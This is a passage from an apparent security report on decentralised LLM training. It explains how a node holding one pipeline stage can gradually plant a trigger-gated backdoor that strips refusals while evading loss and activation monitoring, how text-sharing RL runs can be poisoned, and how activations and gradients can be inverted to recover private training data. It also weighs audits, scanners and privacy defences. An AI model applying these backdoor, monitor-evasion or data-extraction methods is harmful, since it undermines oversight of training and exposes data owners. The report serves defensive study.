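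The attacker holds one middle stage and sees activations and gradients, but not prompts or replies. Before the run, the attacker trains a private copy of the public starting model, changing only the stage they expect to hold. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals unless the trigger is present. The attacker then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get the change that carries the backdoor.

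During the real fine-tuning, the node processes every batch correctly while gradually adding this change to its weights. Adding weight changes learned for two tasks often produces a model that can do both, so the stage keeps learning the intended task while it acquires the backdoor.

Ersoy and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, split into four stages of four layers each. The attacker held the second stage. The model was supposed to learn from conversations about finance. Afterwards, another model judged the trained model's replies to harmful requests held back from training.

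| Fine-tuned model | Safe replies when the trigger was present |
|---|---|
| No attack | 80% |
| Backdoor added gradually | 6% |
| Backdoor added gradually, then safety training | Less than 40% |

The model answered a fifth of these requests even without an attack, so the backdoor accounts for 74 of the 94 percentage points. Gensyn reports that the attacked model behaved much like the clean one when the trigger was absent.

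The safety training removed a backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once, but one inserted gradually still worked on more than 60% of the harmful requests. The safety training used a learning rate one-tenth of that used for fine-tuning, so stronger training might remove more. But it also drew on the same collection of harmful requests as the attacker's preparation, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

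The experiment covered only the fine-tuning of one small model. The attacker knew the model's starting weights and how the organisers had divided it, and held a quarter of its layers. In the running example a stage is only a thirty-second of the model, and nobody has shown that changing so small a part would be enough to plant hidden behaviour. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence apart from the safety training, and no later study appears to have tested any defence against this attack.

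### Loss curves and activations

Monitoring the validation loss may miss an attacker who inserts the change gradually. Gensyn reports that inserting the whole change at the start caused a large spike in the loss, while inserting it gradually left the curve almost unchanged. Gensyn warns that checks based on how well the model is learning may therefore provide no security. Gauntlet, the data-parallel method that scores updates by how much they lower the loss, could have the same weakness, because an update can improve the model on ordinary text and still carry a backdoor.

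Sentinel's activation monitoring would probably also miss a backdoor planted through one stage. The backdoor mainly affects how the model handles text that contains the trigger, and the fine-tuning text need not contain it. If the attacker adds the change slowly, Sentinel's running average can also shift with it. That average consists entirely of the attacker's own signals if the attacker holds the only copy of the stage. But nobody seems to have measured how much a planted change moves activations on ordinary text. Organisers could measure this by planting a harmless backdoor in a test model and running the same ordinary text through the stage with and without it.

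### Being one replica among ten

An attacker who holds the only copy of a stage decides what its weights are. If the stage has ten replicas and the attacker adds a change d to one of them before they are averaged, the shared weights move by only d/10, so planting the full change takes ten times as many additions or additions ten times as large. The attacker in the running example holds about three places, and the chance that two of them are in the same stage is only about 8%.

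Robust averaging can catch larger additions, but small ones are harder to detect. Suppose ten replicas are averaged each round, and the weights of an honest replica typically lie a distance s from the average, in a random direction that changes each round. An attacker who adds a change of length s to one replica, always in the same direction, doesn't stand out much in any one round. But after 100 rounds the planted change in the average has grown to 10s, while the honest replicas' random differences have contributed only about 3s.

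A defender could look for this by adding up each node's differences from the average over many rounds. After 100 rounds, the attacker's total would be about 90s and an honest node's about 10s. Honest nodes whose data or hardware differ consistently from the others' would also build up large totals, and an attacker could reset the count by rejoining under a new name. These figures assume idealised conditions, so the method would need testing on a real run.

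Organisers also have to choose which copy to release. Where replicas average only part of their weights at a time, as in Pluralis-8B, the attacker's replica can contain much more of the backdoor than the others. The released copy should be an average of the replicas or come from a node the organisers run.

Keeping each machine at the stage it was first assigned is meant to prevent theft, but it also gives a saboteur time to add a change gradually. Long and colleagues, who recommend this rule, expect the other replicas to help reveal malicious activity, but someone has to compare the weights.

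Honest training may also wear a backdoor away. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, study trainers who take turns updating a whole model. Suppose a backdoor takes m malicious updates to plant and survives h honest updates in a row. If the attacker gets a share p of the turns and q = 1 − p, a planted backdoor lasts on average

L = (1 − q^(h+1)) / (p · q^(h+1))

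updates. Planting it again takes between 1/p and 1/p^m updates, depending on whether honest updates undo a half-finished attempt. The backdoor therefore works for a share L/(L + replanting time) of the run. In their experiments, m was 2 and h was 27, which gives these results:

| Attacker's share of turns | Share of the time the backdoor works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% to 25% |
| 10% | 64% to 95% |
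| 50% | Almost always |

These values come from a small image classifier, and averaging replicas is different from taking turns. But they suggest that nine honest replicas can't be relied on to remove hidden behaviour that a tenth replica keeps planting.

### Replaying the weight updates

Recomputation is the most direct check, because it can show that a stage's weights moved by more than the optimiser's update. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that fits this problem well, although it was designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. For each block, the company records the activations and gradients at the edges of the layers, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of the steps. The company gives the customer hashes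 of these records so that it can't change them later. The customer then picks blocks at random, and secure hardware recomputes them.

To check three training steps of one pipeline stage (a group of layers), say stage 17, an auditor would need its starting weights and optimiser state, the activations from stage 16 and the gradients from stage 18. Hashes from the neighbouring nodes could confirm that the inputs to stage 17 weren't made up. Each block of steps must start with the weights that ended the previous block, and the weights the node finally hands over must match those at the end of the last block. Any planted change must then occur within a block. The auditor would also need a record of every averaging round, since averaging changes the weights too.

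If the attacker adds to the weights in 20 blocks, an auditor who replays a random 5% of all blocks has a 64% chance of including at least one altered block. At 10%, the chance is 88%. Spreading the change over 100 blocks raises the chance at 5% to more than 99%, but it also makes each addition smaller. With enough blocks, each addition is no larger than the rounding differences between honest participants' GPUs, and the auditor has to accept it.

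Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, try to set that tolerance by repeating honest training on different GPUs and measuring how much the gradients differ. They then reject larger differences. They compare gradients because clipping and scaling can hide a deviation in the weights. They also look at the whole distribution of differences, since a single total can hide a large change to a few numbers.

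None of the tested attacks passed the check, including one in which the attacker knew its limits and steered the training as far as they allowed. Honest training failed the check at most 1.1% of the time. The system increased computation by 14.3%, and it could check stretches of 2,000 steps while storing only the start and end of each stretch.

These are strong results, but OVIG assumes that a single company runs the training and that most auditors are honest. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, and the tests didn't include a prepared change added directly to one stage.

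Other systems aim to reduce the work of auditing. *PoTS* (2025) checks individual steps in about a third of the time a training step takes, by measuring how the model's final layer responds to small changes in the input. *Training Witnesses* (2026) replaces trust in the trainer with hashes of the training process that anyone can check. Both are described for one developer training a whole model, so they would have to be adapted for a split run.

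Seddik and colleagues combine occasional audits with honest updates. They simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious. Honest updates alone left the backdoor working 99.5% of the time, but auditing a tenth of the steps reduced this to 7.2% and added less than 3% to the running time. The audits themselves rejected only about 9% of the malicious updates. Most of the benefit came from choosing a trainer less often each time an audit caught it, which would fail if a caught attacker could return under a new name.

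The defence also requires that attackers not know when training will end, since otherwise they could plant the backdoor in the last few steps. Organisers of a public run reveal this if they announce how much text it will process. They could respond by auditing the final steps more heavily or by running those steps on their own machines.

### Testing the finished model

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them all. Specialised tests are designed to recover the trigger or detect its effects.

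*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same starting model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger.

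The method is less promising against a middle-stage attacker. It failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor lay beyond the layers it scans and those scanned layers were full of other changes. An attacker in the middle of a pipeline might get the same protection because honest participants are changing the early layers. Organisers know where the stages begin and could scan each one separately, but Khilar didn't test this. Attackers who trained their backdoors to keep the score low also escaped detection, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

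Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner runs the model to try to make it reproduce some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of six models. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted resembles this harder case because its replies vary with the request. A model can also reveal its planted behaviour only rarely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the planted behaviour.

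However, a tester may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the backdoors it studied. It may also be possible to weaken a backdoor without finding any trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which had some success at this. Ersoy and colleagues didn't try this technique on their backdoor, though they took their harmful requests from a paper about it.

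Organisers can also test checkpoints during training. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, in which nodes test adapters (small add-on sets of weights) before merging them. Each node gives a neighbour's adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, since a model with a hidden refusal does so more often. Another test checks for refusals the adapter has memorised. The nodes share their results and vote on the copying test.

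CHORUS cut the backdoor's success among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, though rounds took three to four times as long. In its tests, every node could run the whole model, and the only backdoors were ones that make a model refuse. A node with only one stage can't prompt the model by itself, so if the model were split across nodes, the organisers would have to assemble the stages before prompting it. They would also need a different test for backdoors that make the model comply.

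### When participants exchange text

In decentralised reinforcement learning, an attacker can plant behaviour without directly changing anyone else's weights. Each participant holds a full model, writes answers to questions and shares them as text. The others score these answers and train on them. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited the use of one score for the whole answer. If the final result is correct, honest participants' models also learn whatever else the attacker put in the text.

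When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest participants' models inserted an irrelevant phrase in almost all their answers within about 40 rounds. Another attack taught them that 2 + 2 = 5, with about 90% success. These behaviours appear without a secret trigger, and anyone can read the answers that spread them. In a pipeline, by contrast, the attacker changes millions of numbers in a stage that does nothing on its own.

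Robust averaging doesn't help here because there are no gradients to average, but participants can check answers in other ways. If they all hold the same model, they can test whether it would plausibly have produced each word of an answer. This test stopped the irrelevant phrase but not the false sum, since a model might well make that mistake by itself. A separate language model acting as a judge rejected most of the poisoned answers in both attacks, but also about a quarter of the good, honest ones.

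Neither defence stopped an attacker who taught the models to write needlessly long answers. The evidence on malicious code is less clear. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge prevented that attack completely, while Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a post summarising the research, says they couldn't use the judge successfully on programming tasks.

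## Keeping participants from reading the training data

Checks for false signals, skipped work or planted behaviour won't expose a node that only reads the training text. How much this matters depends on the text. If the run uses public web pages, a node that reconstructs them gains nothing it couldn't download. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patient records, every node that handles an activation may be able to recover some of those records.

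Even when the training text is public, privacy can become a problem later. If the finished model answers customers' questions through the same pipeline, the nodes receive activations computed from private prompts.

### Turning activations back into text

The activation inversion attack by Dai and colleagues needs only one middle stage and the public starting model. If the attacker holds stage 17, it works like this:

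1. The attacker downloads the starting model, runs public text through the layers that make up stages 1 to 16, and saves each activation with the text that produced it.
2. The attacker trains a second model on these pairs to turn activations back into text. It has the same kind of layers as the starting model but takes activations as input instead of tokens.
3. During fine-tuning, the node saves the activations it receives from stage 16, and the attacker feeds them to the second model.

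The second model is trained only on the public model's activations, but it also works on activations from the model being fine-tuned because fine-tuning changes them little. The cosine similarity between activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning was close to 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones.

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, each split into six stages with a curious node at the third. They trained the attack models on Wikipedia text. To make the attack harder, they fine-tuned the target models for five passes over the private text, so that the models overfitted and their activations moved further from the public ones.

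ROUGE-1 measures how many words the recovered text shares with the original, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. The lowest scores were for a set of 1,000 invented personal records, which are also the closest to what a real data owner would want to protect. The table shows how often the attack recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
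|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Home address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| 32-character identifier | 17% | 4% | 10% |

The paper's introduction gives the 62% figure for GPT2-XL, but its detailed results give it for Bloom-7B1. The phone numbers and identifiers were random, so the attack model can't have guessed them from general knowledge. Dai and colleagues also prompted the finished models for the same details and recovered at most 18% of the email addresses and 1% of the phone numbers, so the traffic during training reveals far more than the finished model does.

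Having ten replicas of each stage limits what one node sees in a single pass, but an attacker with several nodes sees more, especially over repeated passes. In the running example, the attacker holds about three places. If these are in different stages and routing is random, together they receive 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the text in one pass. Fine-tuning often repeats the data, and after five passes they have received 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%.

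The attack model must have the same architecture as the target. When Dai and colleagues attacked LLaMA3-8B using a model with Mistral's architecture, perplexity on the personal records rose from 13 to about 2,000, which made the output useless. But organisers can't rely on this requirement for protection, because an attacker can recognise the architecture from the layers in their own stage.

### Why gradients are harder to use

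Earlier attacks on data-parallel training recovered text from gradients. The attacker invents some text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the text until that gradient matches the observed one. This requires the whole model, which every participant in a data-parallel run has. A node with only one stage of the model sees just two gradients, its own weight gradient and the activation gradient from the next stage, and it can't calculate either one for invented text. Dai and colleagues therefore use only activations.

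A public starting model partly removes this obstacle, as Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, showed. Applied to stage 17, their method would use the public versions of stages 18 to 32 in place of the real ones. The attacker knows h₁₇, the activation the node sent, and g₁₇, the gradient that came back. The attacker then looks for the words ŷ that minimise

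‖∂L(h₁₇, ŷ)/∂h₁₇ − g₁₇‖

where L is the loss when the public layers process h₁₇ and ŷ is the text they should have predicted. A language model learns to predict the next word, so ŷ is the training text itself, shifted by one word.

Gradients help an attacker most when the private text is unlike anything the attack model was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained an attack model on news articles and used it on a Llama 2 model that was learning from programming tasks. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which is stricter than ROUGE-1 because it also takes word order into account. The attack scored 65% with activations alone and 83% with gradients added. Adjusting the text until its activations matched as well raised the score to 93%.

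Their attacker held 21 of the model's 32 blocks, so it needed only five public blocks to replace the missing end. A node at stage 17 of 32 would have to replace nearly half the model, and nobody seems to have tested whether the gradients would still be useful in that case.

### Whether a later stage sees less

Dai and colleagues found that their attack was less accurate the later the attacker's stage was in the model, though the recovered text remained partly readable. Not telling nodes which stage they hold, as in Long and colleagues' design, probably wouldn't help much, because Chen and colleagues found that an attack model trained on one layer's output also worked on nearby layers.

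*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides these attacks into those that train a model to reverse the activations and those that search for a matching input. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on models that were answering prompts, not being trained. Its search attack needs no examples of similar text, but it needs the weights of the layers before the attacker's. It looks for an input x̂ that minimises ‖f(x̂) − h‖, where f is the function those layers compute and h is the activation the attacker received.

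The table shows results for short prompts on a 32-layer Llama 2 model, using the version of the search that recovered the most prompts exactly at each depth. The second column is an F1 score, which falls when tokens are missing or wrongly added.

| Layer whose output the attacker saw | Tokens matched (F1) | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 83% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 32% |
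| 24 | 75% | 27% |
| 32 | 56% | 4% |

Long prompts were no safer than short ones. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a score of 87%. The search also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, although it took seven times as long.

An attacker who doesn't have the weights can train an attack model on known prompts and the activations they produce. Dong and colleagues reached a score of about 82% this way on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. The method matters for runs that start from random weights, because they offer no public model to study. Once such a model is in service, a node's owner could become a customer, submit known prompts, and save the activations from any that reached the node. Nobody appears to have tried this in a real pipeline.

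Two more studies attack models in use. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the case closest to a volunteer pipeline, in which a participant recovers prompts from the activations the previous participant sends. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, recover the model's answers as well as the prompts. Their attacker runs the middle layers of a fine-tuned model and sees the activations entering and leaving them. The attacker feeds the outgoing activations to the public version of the last layers to get a first draft of the answer, and trains a small attack model on 50 examples to get a draft of the prompt.

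The attacker then corrects the combined draft one section at a time, which works because a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it. Gu and colleagues' attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 for prompts and answers together, where 1 is perfect.

### Private end stages and noise

Even if the data owner runs the first and last stages, a participant running the middle of the model may be able to recover the training data. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, using four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their attacker also knew the current weights of the owner's layers, which is more than an attacker would usually know. Using Chen and colleagues' attack, it recovered nearly all the data, with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00.

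Even without training anything, an attacker did fairly well on long texts by running the received activations through the rest of the model and reading off its prediction of each next word. On counselling conversations, the attack scored 0.65 to 0.71 by the end of training. It improved as training went on because fine-tuning teaches the model to predict those conversations.

Keeping more layers private would help only gradually. In the running example, an owner who kept the first 16 stages would have to supply half of the 320 places, and the layer 16 results suggest that the first volunteer could still read much of the text.

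The usual remedy is to add random noise to the activations or to the token representations at the start of the model. A related method, NoPeek, penalises the model during training if its activations resemble its input too closely. The table shows Jin and colleagues' measurements for their largest model. The accuracy is for sorting bank customers' requests by purpose, which the model did correctly 67.6% of the time before fine-tuning. They measured the extra time on the counselling data.

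| Defence | Bank requests recovered (ROUGE-1) | Counselling text recovered (ROUGE-1) | Accuracy on bank requests | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76.9% | None |
| Noise at the start of the model | 0.95 | 1.00 | 72.5% | 23% |
| Noise on the activations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.7% | 2% |
| NoPeek | 0.89 | 0.99 | 72.7% | 14% |
| Secret adapters (PrivPair) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 75.1% | 39% |

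The first three defences removed between 40% and 70% of the benefit of fine-tuning and hid almost nothing. With all three, the later layers still have to predict the text from the activation, so an activation too noisy for an attacker to read is also too noisy for training.

Attackers can also adapt to noise. Chen and colleagues trained their attack model on noisy activations. It still recovered 56% of the text when the noise was strong enough to raise the fine-tuned model's perplexity to 269, compared with 32 under the weakest activation noise they tested.

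Dong and colleagues found the same in a model answering prompts. They randomly set activation values to zero, and even when this reduced the model's score on a standard test to nearly that of guessing, the recovered text was still similar in meaning to the original. Reducing the model's precision to 4 bits barely affected the attack. Even the lowest level of noise they tried defeated their search method, but an attacker could switch to a trained attack model.

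### Disguises that only the data owner can remove

PrivPair, proposed by Jin and colleagues, avoids the difficulty with two small networks, or adapters, that stay on the owner's machine. The first adds a learned change to each activation before it goes to the volunteers. When the activation comes back from the middle stages, the second adapter uses a record of that change to restore roughly what the last stage would normally have received. The owner trains both adapters together on public text, the first to make the volunteers' predictions wrong and the second to correct them.

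The adapters need little hardware. On a small computer with 8 GB of memory, they added 144 MB to the 2,655 MB that the owner's layers of a 3-billion-parameter model already used. The whole job took 39% longer, mostly because the adapters had to be prepared before the run. Fine-tuning itself was only 5% to 7% slower, so the percentage overhead would be smaller in a longer run. However, the volunteers' stages can't be trained, because they process only disguised activations and PrivPair freezes their weights. That may be acceptable for fine-tuning but rules the method out for training a model from scratch.

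The low recovery scores are less conclusive than they look because Jin and colleagues didn't retrain the attack model on disguised activations. They argue that an attacker would need the first adapter to produce examples for retraining.

But preparing the adapters involves running the same public text through the middle stages both with and without the disguise. If volunteers hold those stages, they can turn the undisguised activations into text and pair it with the disguised ones, which gives them the examples. The owner could avoid this by preparing the adapters on a private copy of the whole model, if they have a large enough machine. This weakness follows from the description of the method and is untested.

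Gu and colleagues propose a defence that also uses adapters. It trains the owner's layers to differ more from the public ones and limits how much information the activations carry about the prompt. They report that it works against their own and other attacks with little loss of performance.

Long and colleagues' changing transforms don't offer similar protection, because they are kept secret from thieves who return later but not from the nodes that use them. An attack model trained on ordinary activations couldn't read rotated ones, but the node at stage 17 receives every new transform at its boundary with stage 16 and can undo the rotation.

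A node that joined late would lack the earlier transforms, but in a fine-tuning run it could compare its first weight matrix U with the public version U₀. If fine-tuning has changed the weights little, U ≈ T⁻¹U₀, where T is the product of all the transforms so far, and the Procrustes calculation would give a good estimate of T. Nobody has tested this either, but the transforms probably add little privacy. To protect privacy, a rotation would have to be secret from every volunteer, as in ConjFormer, which also relied on fine-tuning that moved the weights far from the public ones.

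### Encryption, secure hardware and removing details

Encrypting the links between machines doesn't stop participants from reading the data their own machines process. Homomorphic encryption might, because each machine would compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. Lu and colleagues note that it severely restricts which calculations are possible, and Dong and colleagues consider current versions far too slow to use. Neither group measured the overhead, so organisers would have to measure it for their own model.

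Dong and colleagues instead recommend secure hardware, though they didn't measure its overhead either. Every node that handles private text would need it, since the attack works from a single stage. This requirement would exclude most volunteers, but it might suit a group of hospitals that rent datacentre GPUs and want protection from the companies that own them.

Some defences against other attacks expose the training text to more people. A verifier like Sentinel's reads every activation that crosses its boundary, so a dishonest one could recover far more text than a single replica could. Lu and colleagues duplicate stages, which sends each activation to two nodes instead of one. Spot checks and audits often require somebody to store activations, and anyone who obtains them can try to reconstruct the text. Organisers who train on private data should protect stored activations as carefully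 as the original documents.

The owner can also replace sensitive details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, with invented ones before training. Even a perfect attack would then recover only the invented details. This requires no special hardware. But software that searches for sensitive details will miss some, and a detailed medical history can identify a patient without a name.
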